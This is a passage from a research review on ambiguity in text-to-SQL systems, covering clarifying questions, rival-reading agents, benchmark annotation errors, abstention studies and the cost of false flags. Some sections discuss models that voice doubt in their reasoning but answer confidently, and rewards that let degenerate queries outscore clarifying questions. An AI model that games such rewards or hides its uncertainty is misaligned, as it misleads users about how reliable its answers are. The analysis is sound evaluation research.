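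Liu and Erdelt also tested whether it helps to group the queries by structure and summarise their differences, rather than give the model the raw SQL. Recall was about the same either way. A strong model can evidently identify the differences without the grouping, although a program that computes entropy still needs the groups.

The overall recall is understated because the scoring gave each clarifying question credit for only one ambiguity. The annotations often list the same missing definition twice, once as a phrase in the database question and once as the hidden documentation entry. When the researchers let one clarifying question count for both, recall on the hidden entries rose from 20–30% to 72–86%.

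The 87–93% for vague terms is harder to reconcile with the 29.1% that Gemini 2.5 Flash reached on vague words in Lee and colleagues' benchmark. The models are newer, but the task is also much easier, because the prompt tells them to list every ambiguity and all 300 tasks contain some. A model has to find what needs clarifying, but never has to decide whether anything does. The single-call sampling method produced at least one clarifying question on 98.8% to 100% of the tasks. The test included no clear questions, so it is unknown how often these methods would ask users for clarification that isn't needed. The reported precision of 90% or more doesn't settle this, because it counts a clarifying question as right whenever the judging model thinks it concerns a real ambiguity, annotated or not.

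### Why finding more ambiguities barely helped

Liu and Erdelt then gave the clarifying questions to an agent that could put them to the simulated user, look at the database and submit SQL. This is the share of ambiguous tasks it solved:

| Model | No suggested questions | Questions from the list | List and queries pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air | 16.3% | 25.7% | 25.3% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 22.7% | 30.3% | 31.3% |
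| Qwen3.5-122B | 28.3% | 31.3% | 32.3% |

The list alone added 3 to 9 points. Adding the questions from sampled queries changed the result by at most one point, even though the pooled method had found many more ambiguities.

One reason is that most of the extra finds were choices about the SQL, such as how to treat empty values or which join type to use. The benchmark marks all of these as non-critical, and its tests often accept either option. Another reason is that the agent had a small budget for actions, and each question to the user used up part of it. The agent received about ten suggested questions per task and couldn't ask them all. They weren't ranked by importance, so a question about join type could take the place of one about what the user wanted. Liu and Erdelt proposed such a ranking but did not test it.

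Even a detector that found every ambiguity would also leave many tasks unsolved. Li and colleagues gave their agent the answer to every critical ambiguity before it began, and it still solved only 171 of the 300 tasks, and 225 of the 600 in the benchmark's full version. It failed the other 43% and 62% for other reasons, usually because it didn't write the right SQL. The researchers dropped those tasks from their own experiments, which is reasonable for a study of clarifying questions but makes their success rates higher than an agent would get on the whole benchmark.

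Each task required a model to resolve an ambiguous request and then handle a follow-up. Huo and colleagues originally tested seven models on the full version in 2025. Even the best result, from GPT-5 when it was free to choose its own actions, was only 29.2% of the ambiguous requests and 17.0% of the complete tasks. In a fixed conversation, where a model could ask as many questions as the task had ambiguities plus three, GPT-5 came last, solving 14.5% of the ambiguous requests.

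GPT-5 struggled in conversation partly because of the questions it asked. Its success rate rose significantly when the researchers replaced its clarifying conversation with one conducted by o3-mini or Qwen3-Coder. Claude 3.7 Sonnet improved steadily as the simulated user allowed more turns. So better questions help, as long as they concern something that changes the result and the model can use the answer.

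Results like these depend on the simulated user, because a model could succeed with poor questions if the user revealed the gold query. On a test set of 2,100 questions from models, Huo and colleagues found that ordinary simulated users replied to up to 67.4% of the requests they should have refused. Their simulator classifies each request before writing a reply, which cut the rate to as little as 2.7%. Across the seven models, success rates with this simulator also correlated more strongly with those from human experts (0.84, against 0.61 for an ordinary simulator).

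### Making a second agent look for a rival reading

Independent samples fail when they all share an assumption, because no sample has any reason to differ from the others. Yin, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Ambiguity*, supply that reason. One agent commits to a reading, and another has to find a different one. The system works as follows:

1. The anchor agent states the most likely reading in plain language and how confident it is that no other is reasonable. At 95% or more, the search ends there.
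2. The adversary agent receives that reading and looks for a different one that the question supports. If it finds one, it looks for another, up to five readings in all. The system drops any rival with a confidence below 50%.
3. A further agent turns each reading into SQL, and the database runs the queries.
4. If two readings return the same result, the system drops one of them.
5. If at least two remain, the system asks the user to choose and shows what each would return.

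For "Show $150 wellness programs and day spas", the anchor applied the price to both, while the adversary applied it only to the wellness programs. The queries returned two and six rows, respectively. The user would see both possibilities with their results, which makes the choice easier than comparing two descriptions of a price filter.

The researchers tested the system with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 440 questions from AMBROSIA. They compared it with a simple prompt for the same model and with IntentRL, a smaller model that Saparina and Lapata had trained to write several readings. The last column is the share of questions for which a system returned exactly the right set of results, with none missing and none extra:

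| What the model saw | System | Recall | Precision | Exact set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole database | Simple prompt | 69.7% | 59.2% | – |
| Whole database | Trained model | 85.4% | 75.8% | 20.2% |
| Whole database | Anchor and adversary | 81.8% | 70.7% | 49.1% |
| Schema only | Simple prompt | 61.0% | 53.9% | – |
| Schema only | Trained model | 69.1% | 58.9% | 23.2% |
| Schema only | Anchor and adversary | 75.7% | 65.8% | 46.4% |

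The trained model found more readings than the rival-reading system when the prompt included the data, but its performance dropped much more when the prompt included only the schema. Schema-only prompts are more common in practice because real databases are too large or too private to include. Both systems could still run queries in either setting. The trained model also writes five queries for every question, even a clear one, and it returned extra results for 76% of the questions, compared with 33% for the rival-reading system. Even the lower rate gives users many unnecessary choices.

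These scores are a limited measure of how well the system handles ambiguity, because 309 of the 440 questions are clear, and a system can do well on those by rejecting every rival reading. When the researchers made their system do this, it still had 72.2% recall and 86.2% precision. Accepting every rival reading raised recall to 82.7% and lowered precision to 70.5%. If the whole gain in recall came from the 131 ambiguous questions, recall on those rose by about 35 points, but some of the gain may have come from clear questions that the anchor had misread.

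Raising the adversary's confidence threshold from 50% to 75% increased precision by about five points with almost no loss of recall. Yin and colleagues still recommend a low threshold where missing an ambiguity is worse than asking an extra question.

The adversary still misses some rivals. One question was about the experience a job required, and the table had separate columns for minimum and preferred years. The anchor used the minimum, and the adversary missed that "experience" could mean either column or both. The adversary also produces rivals that the question doesn't support. For a question about horror films and also thrillers with a budget of 20 million, it proposed that the budget might apply to both genres, although the wording fits only the thrillers.

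This design should have a better chance than plain sampling of catching the ambiguity in "enough doses", because the anchor's reading that any dose counts gives the adversary a specific assumption to challenge. The test doesn't show whether the adversary would challenge it, because AMBROSIA doesn't cover words like "enough". Checking the results could also hide the ambiguity. If the adversary proposed "at least three doses" and every patient in the current data had received four, both readings would return the same number and the system would discard the adversary's. The answer would be right for the current data under both readings, but the user would never learn that it rested on an assumption.

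The system is also slow. It took about 40 seconds per question, including 22 for the adversary, although running some steps in parallel would shorten that.

### Choosing the most useful question

A system that has found several differences needs to decide which to ask about first. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Text-to-SQL via Expected Information Gain for Disambiguation*, choose the question whose answer should reduce the entropy most. If Y is the set of candidate queries with their probabilities and X is a choice on which they differ, the expected gain from asking about X is

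I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

where H(Y | X) is the average entropy left after the user answers, weighted by how likely each answer is. Their example is the request "List employees who joined after 2020 in sales", for which a model proposes four queries:

| Probability | Joining date | Columns | Department |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | After January 1, 2020 | All | Sales |
| 0.2 | After January 1, 2020 | ID and name | Sales |
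| 0.2 | From January 1, 2021 | All | Sales |
| 0.2 | From January 1, 2021 | ID and name | Sales or marketing |

The paper uses base-2 logarithms, so entropy is measured in bits. The initial entropy is 1.922 bits. Suppose the system asks about the department. With probability 0.8 the answer is "sales", which leaves three queries and 1.5 bits of entropy. With probability 0.2 it is "sales or marketing", which leaves one query and no entropy. The expected remaining entropy is 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.2 bits, so the information gain is 1.922 − 1.2 = 0.722 bits.

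The same calculation gives a gain of 0.971 bits for a question about the date or one about the columns, because each splits the probability 0.6 to 0.4. By this measure, either is a better first question than one about the department. But the date question is more useful to the user, because the wrong date puts the wrong people on the list, while an extra column does little harm. Expected gain doesn't account for this difference because it measures only how much an answer narrows the candidates.

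Qiu and colleagues tested the method on 290 questions from Spider, using a simulated user to answer the clarification questions. After clarification, 76.6% of the queries returned the correct result, compared with 72.1% when the model asked first about the choice with the highest probability and 73.4% for a version of information gain that treated all answers as equally likely. The gains are modest. The researchers selected questions for which the model's most probable query had a probability below 0.7. This can also happen with a clear question if the SQL is difficult, so the 290 questions may not all have been ambiguous.

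They report larger gains on AmbiQT, a benchmark whose databases contain duplicate or overlapping columns and tables. When two columns fitted the question, their method returned the correct result for 59.4% of questions, compared with 48.6% for the best older system. Much of that difference must come simply from asking for clarification, since the older systems had to guess which column the benchmark counted as correct. On Spider 2.0, a harder benchmark, adding the method to four existing systems raised each one's accuracy by about three percentage points.

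Chan, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2026), in *PleaSQLarify*, criticise this approach for comparing the text of queries, because queries with different text can do the same thing. A system might then ask a question that only distinguishes two ways of writing the same query. Their system groups queries by what they do before it calculates the gain. It also combines related differences into one decision that a user can understand, and shows how each answer changes the remaining candidates. On AMBROSIA, it reduced uncertainty in fewer turns than the methods they compared it with. In a study with twelve participants, the interface helped people notice readings of their own requests that they had not anticipated.

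All of these systems choose among differences between the candidates. If no candidate accounts for "enough", asking the user about the number of doses has an expected gain of zero, however much the answer would matter to her. An option such as "none of these" would at least let her reject the whole set, but she would have to notice from the options that "enough" was missing.

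## Why models favour a query over a flag

A user can reject a set of options only if she notices what is missing from them, so it would be better if the model itself flagged "enough". Researchers have proposed several reasons why models write or approve a query instead. The training data may contain only questions with a single right answer. A model may settle on one reading without checking for others. Its training may also have rewarded guesses, or queries that run. These explanations can all be true, but they call for different remedies, and the evidence for some is much stronger than for others.

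### One gold query for every question

Text-to-SQL datasets usually pair each question with one gold query, even if the question has several readings. In these training examples, ambiguous questions are always answered with SQL, never with a request for clarification. When a test set is built the same way, a clarifying question is scored as wrong, and so is a query based on any reading the annotator didn't choose.

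Klopfenstein, He and colleagues (2025), in *SPOTIT*, give an example from BIRD. The question asks how many male patients had tests between 1995 and 1997, received a diagnosis of Behcet disease and did not stay in the hospital. A patient can have several rows in the examination table, and the two queries count them differently:

```sql
COUNT(T1.id)                 -- gold query: counts examinations
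COUNT(DISTINCT patient.id)   -- a model's query: counts people
```

Klopfenstein and colleagues consider both defensible, the first as a measure of the hospital's workload and the second as a number of patients. A stricter reader would say that "how many patients" means a number of people, so the gold query is wrong. Lee and colleagues take that view of a similar question, about how many people a hospital admitted. It can therefore be hard to tell an ambiguous question from a faulty gold query.

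Both queries return 2 on BIRD's own database, so the official scoring accepts either. SPOTIT turns the two queries into logical constraints and searches for a small database, with at most five rows per table, on which their results differ. The researchers inspected 50 of the mismatches it found for one leading system. In 10% the question was ambiguous, and in 26% the system's query was wrong. Most of the rest had a faulty gold query.

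*Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin, Choi and colleagues, 2026) is a larger audit that found more ambiguity. An AI agent looked for suspicious examples and SQL experts checked them. They found errors in 263 of 498 examples from a subset of BIRD and in 76 of 121 from Spider 2.0-Snow. Ambiguity affected 78 of the BIRD examples and 18 of the Spider examples, or about 15% of the examples audited from each. Seven of those 18 didn't concern meaning, but came from gold queries that strip out quotation marks when the question doesn't ask for that.

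One of their examples asks which driver had the slowest third lap in the French Grand Prix. The race has been held many times, and the question doesn't specify a year or whether to return a name or an ID number. The gold query covers all years and returns the ID. A model can match it only by making the same two choices, and the scoring doesn't require it to mention either. Ding and colleagues cite another BIRD question, about schools in Fresno, which could mean the city or the county.

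These audits show that benchmarks reward silent choices, but they don't show that models learn to guess from them, because both audits examined test sets rather than the larger training sets. The results for CodeS-15B, which was fine-tuned on BIRD by its developers, hint at such an effect. Jin and colleagues corrected 48 of 100 sampled examples and retested 16 systems. Twelve scored higher, but CodeS-15B fell from 56% to 52%. Where the correction changed both the gold query and the question or its supplied definitions, the model lost ten right answers and gained three. In two other cases it had left out `DISTINCT`, as the annotator had. A model that had learned the annotators' habits would behave this way, but three other systems also scored lower, so the result could have another cause.

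*Disambiguate First Parse Later* (Saparina and Lapata, 2025) comes closest to a training experiment. It reports fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on ambiguous questions from AmbiQT, each with two gold queries. With only a prompt, the model found both readings for 12.3% of AmbiQT's test questions, and after training it found both for 63.2%. On AMBROSIA, which has other kinds of ambiguity, the trained model found every reading for only 0.4% of questions, slightly fewer than with the prompt. The model trained on AMBROSIA found every reading for 66.4% of 131 unseen AMBROSIA questions, but for only 10.2% of AmbiQT's.

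Training a model on several gold queries per question therefore changes what it writes, as this explanation predicts. However, the model seems to learn the kind of ambiguity in one dataset rather than a general habit of looking for a second reading. The experiment also lacks the most useful control, a copy of the model trained on the same questions with one gold query each, so some of the gain could come from practice on AmbiQT's databases.

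### The first reading that comes to mind

A second explanation is that models, like people, settle on a default reading and don't consider others. Saparina and Lapata give the example of "return the rating of each hotel" for a database with both star ratings and guest reviews, where the user might want either or both. They suggest that default readings come from patterns in the training data, missing knowledge and the preferences models acquire in later training, though they don't test these causes separately.

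Instead of trying to remove the defaults, they built a system that adds what the defaults leave out:

1. Llama 3.1 8B lists the meanings of the question in plain language.
2. A second copy of the model, trained for this step, reads the question, the database and the list. It adds missing meanings or replies that the list is complete.
3. A larger model, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, writes a query for each meaning.

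To train the second copy, the researchers turned the default meanings into SQL and compared the results with those of the gold queries. If no default matched a gold query, its meaning became something the second copy had to learn to supply. The table gives the share of ambiguous questions for which each method found at least one reading or all of them:

| Method | AmbiQT, at least one | AmbiQT, all | AMBROSIA, at least one | AMBROSIA, all |
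|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write the queries directly | 62.3% | 12.3% | 29.4% | 0.9% |
| List the meanings first | 81.8% | 26.0% | 81.9% | 16.9% |
| List, then self-correct | 77.4% | 13.9% | 65.7% | 5.9% |
| List, then add missing meanings | 92.3% | 53.2% | 84.4% | 18.8% |
| Meanings written by people | – | – | 75.2% | 49.0% |

Listing the meanings usually produced one good reading but rarely all of them, as one would expect from a model with a strong default. Asking the model to correct its own list made matters worse, because it deleted valid readings. The trained copy doubled full coverage on AmbiQT, the benchmark it had trained for, but hardly helped on AMBROSIA. (The first row isn't a fair baseline for the others, since there the 8-billion-parameter model wrote the SQL itself.)

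Default readings can explain only some of the missing queries. Even when people had written out every meaning, the SQL writer produced a full set of correct queries for only 49.0% of the AMBROSIA questions. The plain list scored about 17%, so perfect meanings would add about 32 percentage points. The remaining 51 points reflect difficulty in writing the SQL.

This explanation also fits writing queries better than approving them. A model whose default reading of "enough doses" is "any doses" will write a query without a minimum. But the checkers in Lee and colleagues' benchmark usually judged queries that other systems had written, and they approved some that follow a reading hardly anyone would choose by default, such as one that answers "Sodium?" with the word "Sodium". If defaults drove approval, a checker would accept queries that follow its default reading and question those that follow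 another. Researchers could test this by showing a checker each of AMBROSIA's gold queries in turn, but Saparina and Lapata studied only how models write queries.

### When a guess scores better than a question

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this rewards guessing. Suppose a model gives a 60% probability to one reading of a question. If it writes the query for that reading, its expected score is 0.6, whereas asking the user or saying that it doesn't know scores 0. Any guess that might be right therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining. Of the ten popular benchmarks the paper reviews, nine score this way, and the other gives only partial credit for admitting uncertainty.

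Their remedy is to include a confidence threshold t in the instructions and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If a guess is right with probability p, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.75, an error costs three points, so the guess with a 60% chance has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6. Abstaining is now the better choice. However, the scheme gives "I don't know" zero points and has no separate reward for a good clarifying question, so it would teach a model to stop guessing but not necessarily to ask.

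Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of an error doesn't cover some mistakes caused by ambiguity, such as a reply about mobile phones to someone who meant landlines, because the mistake depends on something outside the prompt. Their argument about scoring still applies to ambiguous database questions, since the test has one gold query and gives no credit for asking for clarification. But the argument only shows the best strategy for a test-taker, and experiments are needed to find out whether training actually pushes models towards it.

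Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) built *AbstentionBench*, a benchmark of over 35,000 questions that a model should not answer outright, such as how much medicine to give a dog whose weight the user hasn't mentioned. They compared two models trained for step-by-step reasoning with the ordinary models they were based on. Reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average, and did so even in mathematics, where it had improved the models' answers. The models often expressed doubt in their reasoning but gave a definite answer anyway.

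The same study followed one family of open models, Tülu 3, through three stages of training. The models first learned to imitate example answers, then learned from comparisons between answers, and finally received a reward whenever a program could verify that an answer was correct. The third stage reduced abstention, as the scoring explanation predicts. For questions with missing context, though, abstention fell most sharply in the first stage, before any such reward. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the training examples included few such questions. If so, the content of the training data contributed to the drop, much as single gold queries might in text-to-SQL.

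A better test is to change the reward. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes models trained on mathematics problems with a reward for saying "I don't know". Changing the size of that reward shifted the balance between accuracy and false answers. A moderate reward reduced wrong answers without severely reducing performance, especially in larger models. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that abstention improved when training rewarded efficient reasoning, so training a model to reason doesn't have to make it worse at abstaining.

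These experiments make scoring the best-tested explanation, but they were done outside SQL. *TrustSQL* (2024), a text-to-SQL benchmark by some of the researchers behind SCARE, does penalise errors. Lee and colleagues now criticise that style of evaluation for recognising only two good outcomes, a perfect query or an abstention. This scoring doesn't distinguish a question the user could clarify from one the database can't answer.

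### Rewards for queries that run

SQL suits training with automatic rewards because a program can run the model's query and the gold query on the same database and give the model a point if the results match. A clarifying question has no result to compare, so it earns nothing. If the designer adds a small reward for any query that runs, to encourage valid SQL, even a degenerate query earns more than a sensible request for clarification.

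Matching results is also a loose test of whether two queries mean the same thing. In a study by Klopfenstein and colleagues, the top system under BIRD's official scoring had an accuracy of 71.3%, which fell to 57.8% when they looked for other databases on which its queries and the gold queries would give different results. Some of the roughly 207 queries that account for the drop were better than the gold queries, but a reward based on BIRD's database would have treated each pair as the same. In the Behcet example, both ways of counting would earn full marks, so the reward would not train the model to recognise that it had made a choice.

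Checkers sometimes treat a non-empty result as success, as one did with "Albumin?", and the repair loop for the cancer database accepted any query that ran. But both systems showed the model the failed query and let it write another. A model never trained with an execution reward might well do the same in that situation.

The closest evidence on the reward comes from the final stage of Tülu 3's training, which rewarded answers that a program could verify, but on mathematics problems and formatting instructions instead of SQL. A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same database questions, including ambiguous and unanswerable ones. One copy would be rewarded only for queries that return the expected results, and the other would also be rewarded for correctly flagging a question. If both copies then approved the same number of bad queries, the execution reward probably isn't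 the cause of those approvals.

### Vagueness and SQL as separate skills

Lee and colleagues offer a broader explanation for the low detection rates they found. They suggest that developers build language models without considering vague language and SQL generation together, which leaves the models biased towards any SQL that seems to fit. Their experiments don't test this hypothesis, because they compare ways of prompting finished models and don't vary the training.

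The hypothesis is plausible because the two skills usually belong to different tasks. In ordinary conversation, a model can respond to "Find patients with sufficient data" by asking what counts as sufficient, but in a text-to-SQL exercise the expected reply is a query. A model could be good at both tasks and still never have practised noticing a vague word while checking SQL. Single gold queries and execution rewards could each produce that gap, so the hypothesis partly overlaps with the other explanations.

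This explanation also predicts that training on vague questions and SQL together should improve detection more than the same amount of training on each alone. If separate training worked equally well, the problem would be that models lack one of the skills, not that they fail to combine them. Saparina and Lapata's fine-tuning results suggest that even combined training might not carry over to new kinds of vagueness, since the models they trained on one benchmark's ambiguities did badly on the other's.

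### Signals before the first word

Better rewards would help little if a model had no internal sign that a question is unanswerable. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for such signs in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Some of their questions had no known answer and others came with a passage or set of documents that lacked the necessary information, but none were about databases.

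Before writing its first word, a model scores every word it could begin with. The researchers took the highest score for any word that starts an answer and subtracted the highest score for any word that starts a reply such as "I don't know". A positive difference predicts that the model will answer. The sign of the difference matched what the model did in 97.6% of cases.

The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions, even when it stayed positive. In random pairs of one answerable and one unanswerable question, the answerable one had the higher margin about 81% of the time. A small group of components, typically about 5% of the model, drove the margin. Components that favour answering tended to act in earlier layers, while those that favour abstaining tended to act later and were often too weak to reverse the decision.

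Strengthening the second group made the models abstain more often, but not more accurately. They answered fewer of the unanswerable questions (19.7%, down from 29.6%) but declined more of the answerable ones (41.5%, up from 32.0%). A small classifier that read the individual components raised the accuracy of the decision from 69.2% to 81.4%, mostly by cutting refusals of answerable questions from 32.0% to 12.7%. If the test contains equal numbers of the two kinds of question, as it appears to, the classifier would still answer about 24.5% of the unanswerable ones, not far below the original 29.6%.

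The same figures show that, before any intervention, these models declined answerable questions about as often as they answered unanswerable ones, so they had no general preference for answering. Single-pass SQL checkers, by contrast, almost never refused a clear question but let through about half or more of the ambiguous ones. Something about the SQL task, its prompt or the presence of a finished query seems to make models favour approval.

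*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports a similar gap in reasoning models, whose internal states distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems more reliably than their replies do. The closest behavioural parallel in text-to-SQL is the agent that planned clarifying questions but dropped some of them once it could write a query. Its failure came after it had identified what was unclear.

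An internal detector trained on general questions may not work for vague database questions. Information missing from a passage is more like a missing column than a vague word such as "recent", since the database may contain all the necessary dates. A detector could instead be trained for databases, but Ding and colleagues say that trained ambiguity detectors often need costly annotations and generalise poorly to new subject areas. They cite *Reliable Text-to-SQL with Adaptive Abstention* (2025) as one example.

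### Listing problems and approving queries

Changing the prompt is another way to test whether models have an ability they don't use. Models found most of the vague terms when Liu and Erdelt told them to list every ambiguity, but Gemini 2.5 Flash missed most vague words when Lee and colleagues let it approve a query. Models may therefore be able to detect vague words but not flag them when there is a query to approve.

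But the two studies used different models, questions and scoring, and the listing study included no clear questions, so it could not measure false alarms. Ding and colleagues base their detector partly on an earlier finding that advanced models agree with human annotators about ambiguity as often as the annotators agree with each other. That is a low standard if the annotators agree on only about 62% of questions, as the two readers of KaggleDBQA did.

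An instruction can raise detection in two ways. It can help a model tell flawed questions from sound ones, or it can simply make the model readier to flag anything. A measure called d′ (d-prime), from signal detection theory, separates the two. It converts each rate to a position on the normal curve, written z, and takes the difference:

d′ = z(share of flawed questions flagged) − z(share of sound questions flagged)

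A checker that can't tell the two kinds apart has a d′ of 0, however often it flags. Here it is for several results from earlier sections:

| Test | Flawed questions flagged | Sound questions flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, plain prompt | 31.9% | 1.2% | 1.8 |
| Lin and colleagues, "may contain errors" | 67.2% | 9.7% | 1.7 |
| Lin and colleagues, "is flawed" | 93.1% | 47.7% | 1.5 |
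| Llama 3 70B on AMBROSIA, "is this ambiguous?" | 81.2% | 73.9% | 0.2 |
| GPT-5 mini on SCARE, single pass | 44.3% | 0.7% | 2.3 |
| GPT-5 mini on SCARE, self-review with its own classifier's output | 68.5% | 2.1% | 2.5 |

For Lin and colleagues, a sound question counts as flagged if it received no SQL. For SCARE, the flawed questions are the ambiguous ones and the sound questions are those with a correct candidate query.

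The three prompts from Lin and colleagues come closest to a controlled comparison, because the models and questions stayed the same. Detection almost tripled while d′ fell slightly, so the warnings made the models readier to flag but no better at telling flawed questions from sound ones. This is good evidence that, with the plain prompt, the models could already distinguish many flawed questions but flagged only the clearest cases. The values are rough because they come from averages over 16 models that responded very differently.

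The evidence is weaker for ambiguous questions, the ones at issue here. With the mild warning, the same models flagged 24% of ambiguous questions and 9.7% of sound ones, a d′ of only 0.6. Having to write SQL in the same reply may have drawn their attention away from the wording, but the result doesn't suggest a large hidden ability to detect ambiguity. Llama's d′ was only 0.2, so a high detection rate alone should be interpreted cautiously.

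GPT-5 mini provides the best evidence that a model can recognise more ambiguity than it reports. When it was given its own earlier judgment of the question, it flagged 24 percentage points more of the ambiguous questions and few additional clear ones. Because that judgment was its own, the model already had the ability to spot the ambiguity but didn't use it in the single pass. Gemini 2.5 Flash, however, caught fewer of the vague words when it judged the question separately.

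A cleaner experiment would test one model on the same set of questions, half of them clear, in three tasks: listing unclear phrases, labelling the question, and approving the query. Each question would keep the same schema, definitions and candidate query across tasks. If the model raised fewer flags in the approval task but d′, its ability to tell vague questions from clear ones, stayed the same, it would be recognising vague wording and approving the query anyway. If d′ also fell, the approval task would be making vague wording harder to detect.

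## Measuring a checker and predicting its errors in use

Some published detection scores come from tests that contain no clear questions. Nobody can calculate d′ from these scores, and a checker that flags nearly everything will do very well on such tests.

### A detection score without clear questions

*CLARITY* (Sarwar, Moghimifar and colleagues, 2026) tested AmbiSQL, the tool by Ding and colleagues that looks for unclear phrases and asks multiple-choice questions about them. The test used clear questions from Spider and BIRD in which GPT-5 had replaced one or two column names with a term that fitted several columns, such as "date" for a table with both production and sale dates. The detection score is the share of questions in which AmbiSQL found an ambiguity. The stricter match score is the share in which another model judged that AmbiSQL's clarifying question and suggested columns addressed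 the inserted term.

| Source | Ambiguous columns | Questions | Detected | Matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | One | 1,102 | 99.6% | 57.8% |
| Spider | Two | 96 | 100% | 20.4% |
| BIRD | One | 405 | 98.9% | 50.1% |
| BIRD | Two | 45 | 100% | 5.4% |

Every question in this test is ambiguous, as are the 40 questions that Ding and colleagues supply for demonstrating AmbiSQL. A program that labels every question ambiguous would score 100% on the test, slightly better than AmbiSQL. The detection score therefore shows that AmbiSQL rarely misses this kind of ambiguity, but not that it can tell an ambiguous question from a clear one. On the 131 ambiguous and 309 clear questions that Yin and colleagues used, the same program's precision would be 29.8%.

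The match score is harder to inflate, because a tool has to identify the right columns. It also better reflects what a user would experience. If the tool asks about the wrong term, the user answers an unnecessary question and the system still has to guess what the unclear term means. Match scores are much lower for questions with two ambiguous columns. If a match requires both columns to be right, a tool that handled each one independently would match 0.578², or 33%, of the two-column questions from Spider, and AmbiSQL matched fewer. The two-column figure for BIRD is very rough, because it is the average of two results, one success in 13 questions and one in 32.

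These results come from AmbiSQL running on GPT-5, which also wrote the questions. With GPT-4.1, the tool detected 84.6% of the one-column Spider questions in which the term resembled the column names, and 94.0% of those in which it only had a similar meaning. But on the two-column questions, it matched 38.5% of the first kind and 48.2% of the second, compared with 15.4% and 25.4% with GPT-5. GPT-5 may have been more likely to flag any question, ambiguous or not, and testing this would require clear questions.

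Detecting an ambiguity is also much easier than writing every valid query it allows. When Sarwar and colleagues asked GPT-5 to do the latter, it produced the complete set 15.0% of the time for questions with one ambiguous column and 5.2% of the time for questions with two.

### From benchmark scores to errors in use

SCARE does include clear questions, so its published scores reveal how often a checker raises false flags. For Gemini 2.5 Flash in a single pass, the calculation for the label "ambiguous" is:

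1. A recall of 31.6% on 1,050 ambiguous questions means about 332 correct flags.
2. A precision of 84.5% means 332 / 0.845 ≈ 393 flags in all, so about 61 were false.
3. The other 3,150 questions received those 61 flags, which is a false-flag rate of 1.9%.

The same steps give 11.5% for GPT-5 mini in two stages (recall 73.7%, precision 68.1%). They give 4.1% for GPT-5 mini's hybrid, which combines self-review with the classifier's output.

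Ambiguous questions make up a quarter of SCARE, and Lee and colleagues say that this balance does not reflect real use. Suppose instead that a hospital's staff ask 10,000 questions, of which 1,000 are ambiguous:

| Checker | Ambiguous questions missed | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, single pass | 684 | 174 | 64.5% |
| GPT-5 mini, two-stage | 263 | 1,036 | 41.6% |
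| GPT-5 mini, hybrid | 315 | 365 | 65.2% |

The same three checkers have lower precision than on the benchmark because there are now nine other questions for every ambiguous one, instead of three, and the checkers can wrongly flag any of them. If only 1% of the questions were ambiguous, precision would fall to about 14%, 6% and 15%, but recall would stay the same.

This assumes that the recall and false-flag rates carry over from SCARE to the hospital. They may not, because a third of SCARE's other questions are unanswerable, while most questions in a hospital are probably answerable. Lee and colleagues also report the share of answerable questions that received a query, which puts bounds on the false-flag rate for those questions. Gemini withheld a query from only about 30 of the 2,100 answerable questions, so it can't have called more than 1.5% of them ambiguous. For GPT-5 mini in two stages,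 the rate must lie between 11.5% and 15.2%. If the hospital's other 9,000 questions were all answerable, Gemini would raise at most about 130 false flags and GPT-5 mini between 1,030 and 1,370, an even sharper contrast than in the table.

### When a question is worth asking

Whether 421 fewer misses justify 862 more false flags depends on what each error costs. Let Q be the cost of a needless question to the user, W the cost of a wrong answer, and p the probability that her question is ambiguous. The system has two options:

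- If it asks, the question is needless with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p)Q.
- If it answers, the answer is wrong with probability p, so the expected cost is pW.

Asking is cheaper when pW > (1 − p)Q, which rearranges to

p > Q / (Q + W)

If a wrong answer is twenty times as bad as a needless question, the threshold for asking is a 1/21 chance, or about 4.8%, that the user's question is unclear. A system should then ask even when it estimates a 95% chance that the question is clear.

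For simplicity, the derivation assumes that a necessary clarifying question carries no penalty and that the system always guesses wrong when the user's question is ambiguous. If half of its guesses matched what the user meant, the expected loss from answering would halve and the threshold would rise to 1/11, or 9.1%.

SCARE's checkers return labels rather than probabilities, but the probability that a question is ambiguous given its label can be calculated from the counts above. If 1,000 of 10,000 questions are ambiguous, Gemini leaves 9,510 unflagged, and 684 of those, or 7.2%, are ambiguous. This is above the 4.8% threshold, so the system should ask about a question even when Gemini has approved it. When GPT-5 mini approves a question, the probability is 3.2% with two stages and 3.5% with the hybrid, which is low enough for the system to answer.

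The next table adds up the costs for 10,000 questions, in units of one needless question and with W = 20Q:

| Policy | 1% ambiguous | 10% ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, single pass | 1,559 | 13,854 |
| GPT-5 mini, two-stage | 1,665 | 6,296 |
| GPT-5 mini, hybrid | 1,032 | 6,665 |
| Always ask | 9,900 | 9,000 |

When 10% of questions are ambiguous, the two-stage checker is slightly better than the hybrid, and even asking for clarification on every question is better than relying on Gemini's single pass. At 1%, asking about every question is by far the worst policy, and the two-stage checker does worse than Gemini. The best choice of checker therefore depends on how common ambiguous questions are and how serious the mistakes are, as well as on recall and precision.

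In practice, Q is unlikely to stay constant. A nurse who has answered ten needless questions may start clicking the first option without reading it, which makes the useful questions less effective. This favours the hybrid over the two-stage checker more than the table shows.

### Scores that penalise wrong queries

Benchmarks can build such costs into the score. Lee, Chay and colleagues (2024), in *TrustSQL*, mix answerable questions with an equal number of unanswerable ones and award points as follows:

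- 1 point for a correct query, or for refusing an unanswerable question
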